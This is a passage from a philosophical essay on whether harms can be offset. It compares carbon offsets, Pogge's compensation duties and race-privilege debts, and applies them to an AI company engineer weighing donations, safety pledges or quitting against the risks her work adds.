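The new claim has a problem with timing. If the plane emits its gas next week and the trees absorb it over a century, people in the near future bear more risk and later generations less. Elson concedes that this could be unjust, but replies that the ticket and the offset both work indirectly, through slow market signals, so there is no clear time gap between their effects. This reply is less convincing than the rest of his case. He thinks the most likely outcome is that neither purchase changes anything, and Lufthansa's prices suggest that some offsets work much sooner than others.

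His defence also requires that nobody can tell in advance who will suffer. That is true of tornadoes and perhaps of an AI catastrophe. But an engineer who builds a translation product knows which profession will lose work. If she then funds research that protects other people, the translators are in William's position and can reasonably complain.

### How much there is to cancel

Offsetting a contribution requires some estimate of its size, and philosophers disagree about how to measure one person's contribution to a harm that many people produce. Suppose a shop orders chickens in batches of 25. A customer who buys one chicken usually changes nothing, but he has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more. His actual effect is either nothing or 25 chickens, and he will never know which. His expected effect, which weights each outcome by its probability, is one chicken, and so is his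 share of the total.

With chickens, the expected effect equals the share, so it doesn't matter which he offsets. For the climate, Broome uses expected effects. In *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*, Broome (2024) says each person's emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm. He estimates that an average American's emissions take half a year from other people's lives if the world responds moderately strongly to climate change, and six or seven years if it responds very weakly. The same emissions can do more than ten times as much harm depending on how the rest of the world behaves.

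In other cases, the expected effect may be zero. Venkatesh describes an example that the philosopher Julia Nefsky adapts from Derek Parfit. Ten thousand people each have a pint of water, and ten thousand thirsty men are waiting in the desert. A cart will divide whatever water it receives equally among the men. If everyone pours in a pint, they relieve the men's suffering, but a single pint gives each man only about one extra drop. Nefsky thinks no single pint could make a difference to how the men feel. If she is right, someone who keeps their pint has no expected harm to offset, though they have withheld one ten-thousandth of the relief. Other philosophers reply that if no drop ever made a difference, all the drops together couldn't make one either.

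The subscriber's $240 a year is more like the chicken if enough cancellations would make an AI company delay a new data centre, since his subscription then has some small chance of tipping the decision. If his money is too little to affect any decision, it is more like the pint, and he has only a share of the harm to offset. Calculating that share would mean dividing the total harm among engineers, investors, customers and others, and Young doubts that anyone can isolate the part each has played.

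Cullity offers some support for starting from the total. In a summary on his page *Climate Change*, he questions the argument that we must offset because of the expected harm of our own emissions, and prefers one based on the harm that emitters do collectively. That argument would give the subscriber a reason to pay even if his own effect were nil. But it would no longer follow that he does no harm once he has paid, because the harm in question is the group's, and the group is still doing it.

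### A job that someone else would take

Appealing to expected effects does not help when someone else would do the same thing. Venkatesh calls this pre-emption and illustrates it with Bernard Williams's case of George, a chemist who thinks nobody should develop chemical weapons. George is offered a job developing them and knows that another scientist will take it if he refuses. His decision to take the job therefore makes no difference to the world, even though the work itself makes a large one.

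Venkatesh thinks pre-emption also affects carbon. Under a cap-and-trade scheme, firms need a permit for each tonne they emit. If I drive less, my fuel supplier buys fewer permits, and another firm can buy them and emit the gas instead. Not all emissions need permits, so cutting mine still lowers the total, but probably by less than a tonne for every tonne I cut.

Suppose again that the engineer's work adds 10 units of expected harm a year, and that her replacement would have added 9.5. Her net harm is half a unit a year. If the replacement would have been just as good at the job, her net harm is zero and she has nothing to offset. If he would have been more reckless, she has reduced the harm by taking the job.

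Defenders of the net-harm view could accept this. If the world is no worse for her being at the company, the engineer's donation has nothing to repair. They may have to accept it, because many carbon offsets work the same way. Broome calls an offset preventive when it stops somebody else from emitting, and by taking the job, the engineer stops somebody else from doing the work. If the flyer can cancel his contribution by preventing someone else's emissions, it is hard to see why she has not cancelled hers, even though the flyer pays for his offset and the company pays her.

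However, if her case is like an offset, it must also meet the conditions for a sound one. Loggers kept out of a protected forest may cut down another, and the candidate she beat to the job may similarly take a job elsewhere. If he joins another AI company, the industry has one more engineer than it would have had without her, and most of her 10 units of harm may be a net addition. If he goes back to writing payroll software, her net harm may be close to zero. Knowing that her own company would have filled the post is therefore not enough to show that she does no net harm.

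A more serious difficulty is that people's individual net harms may not add up to the harm they do together. Suppose 100 engineers together do 1,000 units of harm, and the company could immediately replace any one of them with someone equally good. Each engineer's net harm is then zero, so the sum is zero even though the total harm is 1,000 units. Each figure is correct, because it compares the actual world with one in which only that engineer is missing. But the mismatch suggests that we cannot use these figures to determine who is responsible for the 1,000 units.

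In *Who's Responsible for Offset Harms?*, Chappell (2020) imagines a polluter who pays her neighbour to dispose of his waste cleanly instead of putting it in a river. She then dumps her own waste there, and it ruins a farm downstream. Chappell thinks it is an important mistake to hold only the polluter responsible on the grounds that the neighbour dumped nothing. If the neighbour's waste would have ruined the farm anyway, the polluter's two acts together leave the farmer no worse off.

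Baras gives more weight to personal involvement. He imagines buying a private jet to fly for pleasure, when otherwise someone else would buy it and emit slightly less. He thinks buying the jet would be wrong, though he would think differently if it greatly reduced emissions. He also thinks it is better to add no toxin to a water supply than to add some and take the same amount out. If he is right about the toxin, a contribution can be worse than no contribution even when it is perfectly offset.

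The engineer may well make the world no worse overall, but that figure of zero leaves out part of her responsibility, which is that she is one of the people doing the harm. Venkatesh is sympathetic to act-consequentialism, which judges each act by the difference it makes, but he thinks its supporters should ask whether they can revise it to deal with such cases. He suggests that their solution may be political and collective, like Young's.

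### Offsetting or doing the most good

If someone cares about the total, it is also unclear why she should spend her money on offsetting the harm she caused. Stefánsson compares offsetting a lifetime of emissions with giving the same money to a malaria charity. An average American emits about 1,200 tonnes of greenhouse gas in a lifetime, and the philosopher William MacAskill estimated that the most cost-effective charity could offset that for $5 a tonne, or $6,000. The offset would save between half a year and seven years of life in total, spread over billions of people. The Malaria Consortium can save a life for $3,000 to $5,000, so the same $6,000 would save one or two people. Most of the people it saves are young children, who can expect to live another 57 years or more. On these figures, the malaria charity saves at least eight times as many years of life. Stefánsson notes that most serious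 offset providers charge about $15 a tonne, three times as much as MacAskill's estimate.

Broome accepts this kind of comparison. He says someone who only wanted to improve the world should keep emitting and give the money to a tuberculosis charity. He still recommends offsetting, because it is normally unjust to harm some people in order to do more good for others. Stefánsson replies that offsetting doesn't satisfy justice either, since it usually helps people other than those the emitter has harmed. That leaves the general reason to do good, which favours the malaria charity.

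Elson's argument gives Broome a reply. If an offset returns everyone's risk to what it was, a flyer who buys one has done something for each person he endangered, which a malaria donation doesn't do. Stefánsson grants that this may be a reason to offset, but he thinks it is a weak one because the flyer adds so little to each person's risk. He thinks saving a child's life outweighs it. His argument is about how to spend the $6,000 once someone has decided to emit, so it doesn't show that the malaria donation makes the emissions permissible.

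Berkey goes further in *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*. He imagines Jennifer, who relaxes by driving through a wealthy neighbourhood in a car that emits a mildly carcinogenic gas. Five drives have raised each resident's risk of cancer by about a hundredth of one percent. For $1,000 she could offset the risk to the people she wronged by removing as much gas as she released. Berkey thinks she may have stronger reason to clean the air in a poor neighbourhood, where cancer rates are 25 times as high, or to give to a malaria charity. The wealthy residents have more than they would have in a just society, and he thinks this weakens their claim on her limited money. She should probably still apologise to them. The argument might apply to a rich lawyer who loses some work to the engineer's company, but not to a call-centre worker who loses her job.

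ClaireZabel (2016), in *Ethical offsetting is antithetical to EA*, raises the effective altruist objection that donors should give where money does the most good, and adds that people choose their offsets arbitrarily. For example, someone who buys milk from a badly treated cow could offset the harm by helping that cow, cows in general, all farmed animals, or whoever needs help most.

Her first objection is strongest when the offset comes out of money a person would have given away anyway. If the subscriber already gives a tenth of his income to the best charities he can find, and pays for an offset by eating out less, the charities lose nothing. He could do more good by giving them the offset money too, but the same is true of whatever he spends on restaurants.

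The engineer's $40,000 would save between 8 and 13 lives at Stefánsson's prices. If she gives it to AI safety instead, an effective altruist will want to know whether it does more good there, and the answer would be the same for a baker with $40,000 to give. She may have learned from her job which research is worth funding, but the harm her job does gives her no special reason to fund it. Stefánsson does recognise special reasons to repair harm, but they are reasons to repair it for the particular victims. If he breaks Abel's window, he owes Abel a repair, and he can't meet that obligation by fixing Beatrice's bicycle.

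## The view that participants owe compensation to the victims

Stefánsson owes Abel a repair because he broke Abel's window himself. Thomas Pogge thinks that citizens of rich countries have a similar debt to the global poor, whom most of them have never met. In his view, they owe it because their governments help to impose rules on the world economy that keep people poor.

### Pogge's two duties

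Corvino and Pirni describe two ways in which Pogge thinks the global order harms people in poorer countries. Rich countries have kept their markets closed in sectors where poorer countries could compete, while making those countries open theirs. Foreign partners also tolerate corrupt rulers who seize or waste their countries' money and natural resources. Citizens of rich countries support these policies with their taxes and votes.

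Some countries have prospered under the same global rules as poor ones, so critics blame poverty on local causes such as corruption. Pogge compares this to a class in which some pupils do well and others badly. The differences don't show that the teaching is good, because the successful pupils may have done well in spite of it. The comparison shows that global rules could be partly to blame, but not how much they contribute, and the amount of any compensation depends on that.

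Mathias Risse, a philosopher who disagrees with Pogge, points out that about 75 percent of the world's people lived on less than a dollar a day before the industrial revolution, compared with about 20 percent when he wrote in 2005. If nearly everyone is better off than their ancestors were, it is hard to see whom the global order has harmed. Corvino and Pirni answer that we can also compare what workers receive with a fair share of the wealth they help to produce. Pogge compares the present with another path globalisation could have taken, on which he thinks severe poverty would be a fraction of its current size. Similarly, a translator who loses work to an AI chatbot but gets better medical advice from it may be better off overall than she was ten years ago. She could still have a complaint if fairer rules would have let her keep more of her income as well.

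Uwe Steinhoff objects that paying taxes and voting can't make people responsible for whatever their government does. If they did, a man who pays taxes and votes would share responsibility for his government's decision to kill him. Corvino and Pirni accept that a single citizen can't change the global order, but they think citizens who don't try to bring others together to change it are still responsible for the continuing injustice.

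According to an editor's summary of Pogge's *"Assisting" the Global Poor*, people must cause less harm and compensate those they still harm. Hardly anyone can leave the world economy, so reducing the harm mostly means pressing for reform. Pogge derives both obligations from the negative duty not to harm people, which he considers stricter than the positive duty to help them. Peter Singer, by contrast, argues that the rich should give because they can prevent a great deal of suffering while giving up little themselves.

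Pogge's wording suggests that protecting victims can't replace reform. *Contributing and Benefiting* (Anwander, 2005) quotes him as saying that donations protect the poor from "the effects of global rules whose injustice benefits us and is our responsibility". A donor may prevent some of those effects and still be responsible for the rules. But Pogge's reasons for preferring reform are largely practical. According to Kate Yuan's *Global Justice*, he argues that a small change in trade or patent rules can do more about poverty than private giving, that the side effects of rules are easier to correct, and that reforms last without people having to keep deciding to give. If donations worked as well as reform, Pogge could no longer rely on these reasons, only on the claim that the rules themselves are our responsibility.

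### Six principles for donors

Yuan thinks that Pogge's emphasis on reform has left individuals without much guidance. Many rich countries have repeatedly promised since 1970 to spend 0.7 percent of national income on aid, but in 2020 the figure was 0.33 percent. In the meantime, many people want to give money now. She therefore takes four principles that Pogge wrote for human rights organisations, applies them to individual donors and adds two of her own (E and F). Other things being equal, including cost, it is more important to:

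- A: protect a person from a more serious harm than from a lesser one;
- B: protect people who would otherwise suffer more of the harm in question;
- C: protect more people rather than fewer;
- D: choose cheaper projects over more expensive ones;
- E: protect people from what they themselves consider harmful;
- F: protect people from harms for which the donor is more responsible.

An effective altruist could accept most of the first four. The main exception may be B, which gives extra weight to people who are already badly off. If a stove would do equal good in two villages, under B it should go to the poorer one.

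Under E, donors should respect the priorities of the people they help. Some refugees may think it worse to neglect a religious duty than to go hungry. If the duty costs a modest amount, Yuan thinks donors should help them fulfil it, because under fairer rules the refugees would have had the money to make that choice. One Laptop per Child, launched in 2005, ignored its recipients' needs by sending laptops to children whose schools often lacked reliable electricity, internet access and trained teachers. By the same reasoning, a donor who wants to compensate translators should ask them whether they would prefer cash to a programming course.

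F depends on what people knew and what they could have done in their position. Yuan says that World Bank officers are more responsible for the effects of policies they approved. She says the same of technology company employees who know a product spreads disinformation on a large scale and choose to stay silent.

GiveWell, which ranks charities by cost-effectiveness, invites donors to pick whichever of its top charities they prefer. Yuan thinks that donors' preferences should not matter, because they are making up for a wrong rather than giving a gift. She also complains that effective altruists who recommend earning money to donate it don't ask enough about how people earned it. Donors may be willing to hear that they are making up for a wrong. Yuan cites a 2022 experiment by Luke Buckland and colleagues in which Pogge's argument produced a statistically significant increase in donations.

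Pogge raised a difficulty for F in correspondence with Yuan. One group of people may be larger and in greater danger, while the donor is more responsible for another group's plight. Yuan allows the donor to help the first group if this would do far more good, though she expects such conflicts to be rare. But a debtor who spends the money elsewhere normally still owes it, however much good it does there. A defender of compensation should therefore say, as Berkey does, that the donor still has obligations to the people she passed over.

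### Gains that continue during a campaign

Yuan says that citizens who actively work against unjust policies may be exempt from the debt. Corvino and Pirni disagree. They imagine two women, Charlotte and Jane, who put the same effort into campaigning against sweatshops in different cities. Charlotte's candidate wins and Jane's loses, only because Charlotte's city is more receptive. Corvino and Pirni think both women have done what Young asks of them.

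Charlotte then takes a better-paid job at a private school whose owner grew rich from shares in a company that benefits from sweatshops. The owner's taxes also help pay for public services in both women's cities, and neither woman can opt out of benefiting. Careful shopping doesn't solve the problem either. When new clothes are cheap, people buy more of them and give more old ones away, so sweatshops also lower the price of second-hand clothes.

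Corvino and Pirni think campaigners should not keep these gains. They imagine that someone pays a gang of five to beat up a teacher. One member refuses to take part and tries to talk the others out of it, but they go ahead, and all five receive the money. Corvino and Pirni think he must give up his share even though he behaved well. A substitute who earns a day's pay by taking the class while the teacher recovers may keep it, because she has no link to the gang. They think a campaigner is more like the gang member than the substitute, since she belongs to the unjust order and could help to change it.

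The comparison is imperfect because the gang member's money is a fee for the beating, while Charlotte's salary is for teaching. Corvino and Pirni recognise that only part of an employer's money may come from injustice. If 15 percent of the owner's wealth came from exploitation, Charlotte would have to turn down the whole job to avoid it, and they think this would demand too much of her and her family. They want people to pass such gains on instead, ideally through an income tax that governments collect and a global body distributes. Until such a tax exists, people could donate part of their income to organisations that fight poverty.

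Corvino and Pirni admit that nobody can work out exactly what each person owes. They deny that the total would be crushing, and cite Pogge's calculation that rich countries could have ended severe poverty with a yearly sum equal to 0.67 percent of 2005 GDP. But that figure is the cost of ending severe poverty, not an estimate of what anyone gained from injustice.

This reverses the structural argument against offsetting, according to which an engineer who donates still has a responsibility to take political action. Corvino and Pirni would add that an engineer who spends every evening organising her colleagues still owes money for as long as she profits from an unjust order. Young might reply that giving up unjust gains is only one of several ways to take political responsibility. Corvino and Pirni answer that it isn't optional, because everyone who keeps receiving the gains has to give them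 up until the order is just. On their view, a donation can't replace political action, but it can pay a debt that political action leaves unpaid. It doesn't matter that the donation leaves the structure in place, because returning a gain need not be an attempt to change anything.

Giving up a gain may not be enough to compensate the victims. A factory owner might save $1,000 by not building a fire escape, and a worker might then suffer injuries that cost her $50,000. If he gives her the $1,000, he no longer profits, but she is still $49,000 short. Anwander therefore treats contributing to an injustice and benefiting from it as two separate grounds for owing something to its victims. Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, reports Avia Pasternak's proposal that someone who benefits innocently should give up the benefit, but someone who knows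 about it, seeks it out or could easily avoid it may owe the victims more than she gained.

### Putting a figure on race privilege

In *Offsetting Race Privilege*, Dunham and Lawford-Smith (2017) try to calculate what one group of beneficiaries owes. They define race privilege as an undeserved advantage that people have because of their racial group, with a corresponding disadvantage for another group. For example, they cite an experiment in which employers called applicants with white-sounding names for interviews about 50 percent more often than applicants with African-American-sounding names. Being safe from police shootings while unarmed is not a privilege, because everyone has a right to that.

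On this view, people can owe compensation for an advantage that has not yet done them any good. Dunham and Lawford-Smith discuss a white woman whose parents neglected her because of drugs, and who now has no job and relies on food banks. They think she still has race privilege, because her name and skin colour would help her if she applied for a job or a loan. They conclude that she owes something, though perhaps less than others do.

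They measure the amount by income. In their example, a white woman in the middle of the income range for white Americans earns $23,462 a year, and someone in the middle of the range for the whole society earns $21,544. She owes the difference, $1,918 a year, which she may give in money, time or effort. At the average American wage of $22.64 an hour, this comes to just over seven hours a month.

A white man near the top of the range, earning $229,674, owes $31,842 a year. At the same hourly rate, he would have to work 27 hours a week to pay it off. Dunham and Lawford-Smith don't think this is too much to ask, since he can pay in money. They also note that a single hourly rate doesn't reflect differences in what people earn. If his time is worth about $110 an hour, he owes fewer than six hours a week.

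Many acts count towards the debt, as long as the person can reasonably expect them not to be futile. People can join or give money to groups that oppose racial injustice, press employers to remove names from job applications, or support integrated schools. People with no money or time to spare can object to racist remarks and vote for parties with policies against racial injustice.

Direct payments to disadvantaged people do not fit the proposal. Dunham and Lawford-Smith think such payments could relieve the guilt of the privileged while leaving in place the institutions that cause the differences. They want contributions to go toward changing those institutions, and expect the amounts people owe to fall as the institutions change.

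Like Corvino and Pirni, they base the debt on what a person gains from injustice. But they agree with Young about what it should achieve, so theirs is not really a compensation view. Unlike Young, they let a person pay the whole debt by cheque if the money goes to the right organisation. They also say that the privileged would wrong people disadvantaged by racism if they failed to pay, so it is odd that the payment need not compensate those people. A campaign for anonymous job applications may help a woman's daughter get interviews, but it doesn't make up for the interviews the woman lost over the past ten years.

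### What the engineer would owe

Compensation alone does not justify the engineer in keeping her job. Lawford-Smith observes that avoiding complicity in an injustice seems better than remaining complicit and making up for it. She excuses people who can't avoid complicity without an unreasonable burden, as shoppers often can't when companies hide how they make their products. The engineer could avoid it by taking the job that pays $150,000, which would be a large pay cut but not much of a hardship. If she stays, Pogge's first duty still requires her to work for reform.

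If an AI company employee owes compensation, she has to find out who should receive it. The clearest recipients would be any people in poor countries who label data for her company at very low wages. The company would save money at their expense, much as clothing companies do with sweatshops, and some of the savings may reach her as salary.

Translators who lose work to her company's products have a weaker claim. The company may gain the business they lose, but a firm that wins customers by charging less does not usually wrong its competitors. Their claim would be stronger if the company had trained its models on their translations without asking or paying them. She gains almost nothing when a fraudster uses the company's chatbot, so anything she owes the victims must rest on her contribution to the fraud.

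The amount the engineer owes depends on how much of her salary comes from injustice. She earns $250,000 a year more than she would in her next-best job. If all of that is unjust gain, her $40,000 donation returns 16 percent of it. If the share is 15 percent, as in Corvino and Pirni's example of the school owner, she owes $37,500, which her donation covers. No one has established either share. If Pasternak is right, the engineer may also owe more than she gained, because she knows what her company does and could work elsewhere.

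Askell's requirement that an offset be money the donor would not otherwise have given matters less here. If the engineer owes a data worker $15,000 and pays it, she has paid her debt even if she would have given away $15,000 in any job. But she can't also count the payment as generosity. Her actual donation does not pay the debt, because it goes to AI safety researchers, who are not her victims.

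This view applies less well to a possible future catastrophe. Compensation makes up for a loss, and the people a catastrophe might harm have not yet lost anything. The engineer could invest money now for workers who will lose their jobs in the 2030s, but she can't compensate people who would die in a catastrophe, and if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay. Perhaps people have a claim merely because AI companies expose them to risk, but then everyone alive has that claim, including the engineer.

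Pogge describes an "intermediate duty" to prevent or mitigate harm that one would otherwise cause or take part in causing. It is less strict than the duty not to harm and stricter than the duty to help strangers. If the engineer's work makes a catastrophe more likely, a grant to safety researchers that reduces the risk could help her meet this duty. F also gives extra weight to harm a donor would have caused.

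Yuan would probably not want the engineer to spend the whole $40,000 on the safety grant, because Yuan thinks donors should give priority to existing and near-term suffering. She criticises effective altruists for treating extinction as the overriding concern. But A and C may favour the grant, since a catastrophe would do more serious harm to far more people. For uncertain projects, Pogge multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability, so the comparison depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the grant would reduce that likelihood. Even if the grant ranked higher, the engineer would still owe the data workers compensation.

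## The view that some contributions cannot be made good

Suppose a man murders a business rival and then gives $10,000 to a malaria charity. At the prices Stefánsson quotes, the donation will save at least two lives, so more people are alive than if he had done neither. He claims to have done more good than harm, though not to have cancelled the murder, and he can't compensate his victim, who is dead. Hardly anyone would accept his claim as a defence.

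John and colleagues use a similar case. Marvin, who enjoys arson, burns down a house with a family of six inside, then pays for safer buildings in poor countries, which prevents at least six similar deaths. John and colleagues point out that a passenger who flies and pays for trees seems to be doing the same kind of thing. Both do harm, do similar good, and hope that the good will make the harm permissible. If we accept the passenger's offset and reject Marvin's, we need to explain the difference, and the engineer needs to know whether her case is more like the passenger's or Marvin's.

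### Rights, norms and character

Many people would say that the rival had a right not to be killed, which only he could waive. *Can we offset immorality?* gives a milder example, in which someone has promised to attend a friend's game but works late and takes the friend out to dinner instead. If the friend prefers the dinner, he can release her from the promise, and they are both better off. The rival never waived his right, and the people the charity saves can't waive it for him. Most defenders of rights allow exceptions when killing one person is the only way to save a great many, but the murderer could have donated $10,000 without killing anyone.

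Someone who judges acts only by their results could also say that he should have donated and left the rival alive. Askell doubts that this objection is decisive. If the murderer would never have donated without killing, he would not have brought about a world with the donation and no murder. The objection is also too broad, because it condemns people who harm nobody but could have given more to charity.

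She herself rules out offsetting serious wrongs for different reasons. The worse a wrong is, the less likely it is that committing and offsetting it is the best thing a person would actually do. It would also be terrible to live in a society where people could buy their way out of wrongs, so anyone who does this weakens a valuable norm. And a person who gets used to offsetting will probably do more harm over a lifetime than one who tries to behave well.

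Askell concedes that these reasons depend on circumstances. Suppose a dying man poisons his rival without anyone finding out and leaves his fortune to charity. The murder doesn't weaken the norm against killing, and he will die before a worse character could lead him to do more harm. Most people would still think the murder wrong, so norms and character can't be the whole explanation. They matter more for the engineer, whose colleagues can see what she does and who faces the same choice every year.

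The blogger Scott Alexander agrees with Askell that people can offset carbon but not murder. He thinks she is wrong to draw the line at how serious the act is, and instead distinguishes between goodness, morality and law. Goodness is about which states of the world are better. Morality, as he uses the word, is a set of workable rules that people in a community share and rely on, so breaking one betrays their trust as well as making the world worse. Law consists of the rules that police and courts can enforce, some of them drawn from morality.

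Alexander thinks people can offset making the world worse but not breaking a moral rule. The owner of a power plant that emits a million tons of carbon a year does a lot of damage but breaks no shared rule, so he can make up for it by preventing 1.1 million tons of emissions elsewhere. Spitting in a stranger's face does far less damage, yet Alexander would be uncomfortable with someone who did it and then donated to a fund that prevents spitting. He allows an exception when the good plainly outweighs any damage to the rules, such as curing cancer forever.

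By this test, the engineer can probably offset her work, since most people see nothing wrong with a job at an AI company. But the test relies heavily on what people happen to accept. A slaveholder in a society that approved of slavery broke no shared rule either, and he could not have made up for keeping his slaves by paying to free someone else's.

Alexander raises a related problem about eating meat. Animal-rights activists are trying to establish a norm against it, and someone who eats a cheeseburger in front of others makes that harder. A donation to an animal charity doesn't undo that effect. People who want AI work to become disreputable could make the same complaint about the engineer.

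### A small risk of a very large harm

John and colleagues argue that there is no plausible place to draw the line between wrongs that a donation can make up for and wrongs that it cannot. Suppose that a donation can make up for some wrongs but not for murder. We can imagine a series of wrongs from a minor one to murder, each only slightly worse than the one before. If a donation can make up for one of them, it seems that a larger donation should make up for the next, and so on up to murder. To stop the series, we would have to say, for example, that $10,000 to a workplace safety charity makes up for breaking a colleague's arm, but that millions would not make up for breaking it very slightly more viciously. They conclude that helping somebody other than the victims never makes a wrong permissible. They allow that someone who has already flown may be obliged to pay for trees to offset the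 emissions, but they think the flight was still wrong.

A defender of rights might reply that murder is different in kind from lesser wrongs, so the series has a gap. John and colleagues fill the gap with acts that risk killing someone. The chance might be one in a million, or two in a million, and so on up to certainty, and no single step makes the act much worse. Alexander has a partial answer, because he thinks shared rules often need exact cut-offs, such as an age of consent of 18, even though nobody could justify the exact point chosen. That explains why a community might pick a point in the series, but it doesn't help the engineer decide where to stop if her community has not picked one.

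Her case is especially hard because the risk is tiny and the harm is enormous. In the earlier illustration, her work raises the probability of a catastrophe by one in a billion. Suppose the catastrophe would kill everyone. The added risk gives no individual much reason to worry, but because about eight billion people are alive, it amounts to eight expected deaths. Her work looks harmless if we consider each person's complaint separately, but very few people would think a salary could justify it once we add up the risks.

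Barry and Cullity (2021) ask when someone can make a risky act permissible by also reducing risk. They later explain their view in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?* with a lottery, drawn from a bag, that decides who will suffer some harm. Shaking the bag before the draw will probably change who is harmed, but it imposes no risk, because everyone's chance of being harmed stays the same. Similarly, if Meg takes her motorboat out on a river and runs a machine that extracts as much toxin as the boat releases, the people downstream face the same risk as if she had gone rowing.

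On this view, the size of a possible catastrophe doesn't by itself prevent an offset. If the engineer could remove as much of the risk as she adds, she would be like Meg.

John and colleagues don't think restoring everyone's chances is enough. They imagine Carolina, a mercenary who fires into the air so that the bullets will come down on a crowd of civilians. Before they land, she has second thoughts and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd. She can't tell who will pick it up, so each civilian's risk of death falls back to what it was before she fired. She has still acted wrongly, and John and colleagues think any principled account that condemns her must condemn the flyer too. But Carolina fires in order to kill people, so someone who thinks intentions matter can condemn her without condemning the flyer or the engineer.

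Barry and Cullity also limit what counts as reducing a risk. Berkey (2024) sets out these limits in *When Is It Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* and then criticises one of them. In his example, a boater releases 100 units of toxin, which causes one expected death from cancer downstream. If the people downstream have already paid him to extract 100 units, the extraction doesn't offset his trip, because he owed it to them anyway. Similarly, if the engineer's contract requires her to test models for dangers, the tests don't offset the rest of her work.

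Now suppose the boater pays his neighbour Ned to cancel a trip that would have released 100 units, and then goes boating. The river contains no more toxin than if he had stayed home and let Ned go. Barry and Cullity still think his trip is wrong. They hold that people get no credit for stopping someone else's risky act, and therefore compare the result with a river on which neither man went boating.

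If this view is right, many donations to AI safety will not work as offsets. A grant to a campaign that persuades a rival company to cancel a reckless project is like paying Ned, and taking a job to keep out a more reckless candidate is too. Paying to protect hospital computers from AI models that criminals can already download is more like running the extractor. Research that would make future models safer is harder to classify, because it reduces a danger that other people have not yet created.

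Berkey thinks Barry and Cullity's rule can leave the people downstream worse off. Suppose the river already contains 1,000 units of toxin, Ned would cancel his trip for $50, and extraction costs $1 a unit.

| What the boater pays for | Cost | Toxin left in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting 100 units, while Ned also goes boating | $100 | 1,100 units |
| Ned's cancellation | $50 | 1,100 units |
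| Ned's cancellation and extracting 50 units | $100 | 1,050 units |

Barry and Cullity's rule permits the first option and forbids the third, although the third costs the boater no more and is better for everyone downstream. Berkey would require the boater to spend at least $100, the cost of full extraction, in whatever way reduces the risk most. The boater then couldn't get a cheaper offset just because Ned was about to do something wrong.

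Berkey agrees with Barry and Cullity that if nobody has an extractor, the boater must stay at home, because no amount of fun on the water could justify an expected death. So if the engineer cannot remove the kind of risk she adds, both views count against her doing the work, at least if she does it for the salary. The comparison is weaker if her models also help to cure diseases, because the boat trip benefits only the people on board, while the engineer could argue that the people she puts at risk also stand to benefit.

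### Refusing to do the work

On the refusal view, someone who thinks her work on AI could help cause a catastrophe should not do it, even if she gives money away. Her own estimate of the danger therefore matters a great deal. A commenter on *Safety researchers should take a public stance* called dangerous superintelligence the top threat to humanity, but felt good about accelerating AI at OpenAI because the odds of it killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades seemed tiny. The post, by Ishual and Bagiński, is about people who join AI companies to make them safer, even though they think the race between the companies is unacceptably likely to end in extinction and would prefer a ban.

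In 2026, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a pledge for safety staff at AI companies on the forum LessWrong. They would promise not to do capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. Before starting any project, even one described as safety work, they would consider whether it does more good than harm. They would also resist the easier promotions that capabilities work can bring, and keep in touch with people outside the companies whose judgement on safety they respect. Gao said he had kept to roughly these rules during his five years at OpenAI. He thought some safety work at the companies was worthwhile, but that the average project was probably harmful.

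One commenter thought the pledge would achieve little, because safety staff help advance capabilities anyway, and said it would be better to quit. His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers presented it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots more useful and, he argued, sped up the race. Gao answered that his own pledge would have stopped him from working to improve that method.

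Another commenter replied that when a worried employee quits, the company hires someone slightly less competent and much less concerned about risk. If many people quit, the companies would disclose less about dangerous incidents and do less to support regulation or a pause. He guessed that shaming researchers into leaving might slow AI progress by 1 percent and reduce awareness of risk in the field by 10 percent.

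The first commenter thought this was the wrong comparison, because a person who quits can put the same effort into opposing the company from outside. He thought Daniel Kokotajlo had done more good by leaving OpenAI than he could have by staying. He also wanted a wider campaign to turn the public against AI, like the one against nuclear power.

Neither side offered data, and one well-known departure doesn't show what usually happens when people leave. The argument for staying also applies only to people whose concern about risk changes what their company does, which may not include an engineer who builds more powerful models and keeps her worries to herself. Someone who thinks the work is wrong in itself will not be persuaded to stay by the argument that her replacement would care less about risk.

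Others in the thread suggested that people pledge not to join frontier AI companies, or that staff donate to offset their work. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* instead proposes a conditional pledge. Employees would agree to stop advancing AI models for at least a set number of months, but only if enough people at every frontier company also signed. They could, for example, take unpaid leave or refuse to work on anything except safety projects. This would make it harder for a company to replace the people who stop, and it is close to the joint action Young asks for. But signatories keep working until enough others have signed, so the pledge doesn't satisfy someone who thinks they should already have stopped.

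80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, takes a position between quitting and staying. In its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024), it counts some jobs in safety, security and policy at these companies among the best ways to reduce the danger, but thinks the overwhelming majority of jobs there speed up AI development. As a rule of thumb, it advises against taking work whose main effect is to bring about AI powerful enough to transform society before anyone knows how to make it safe. It allows exceptions, for instance where a particularly responsible company could keep more careless ones from taking the lead.

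80,000 Hours gives little weight to the excuse that someone else would do the job. A company usually offers a job to the candidate it expects to do it best, so if the work is harmful, that person will probably do more harm than the next candidate would. Even if the work would go ahead without them, 80,000 Hours sees a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work oneself.

The guide also warns that colleagues may lead employees to take the risks less seriously, and that high pay can make it hard to leave. Donating part of the salary may not make leaving easier, because a donor who believes in the cause has another reason to keep earning. Someone in the LessWrong discussion therefore suggested that staff give almost everything above about $100,000 to a random, ineffective charity. The engineer would lose most of her financial motive for staying, but the $300,000 she gave away each year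 would do very little good.

80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* advises company employees to use their influence while they have it. Its examples include OpenAI employees who stayed, raised concerns about the company's political activities, and got clarifications and commitments from it. Among those who left, Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance work, is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo founded a research group that forecasts the future of AI.

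### What refusal asks of the subscriber and the citizen

The subscriber can cancel today and save $240 a year. But his employer may expect him to use a chatbot, and his bank and phone company may rely on AI whether or not he uses it. If, like Lawford-Smith, we excuse people who can't avoid taking part without an unreasonable burden, he may have to give up only the chatbot he pays for himself.

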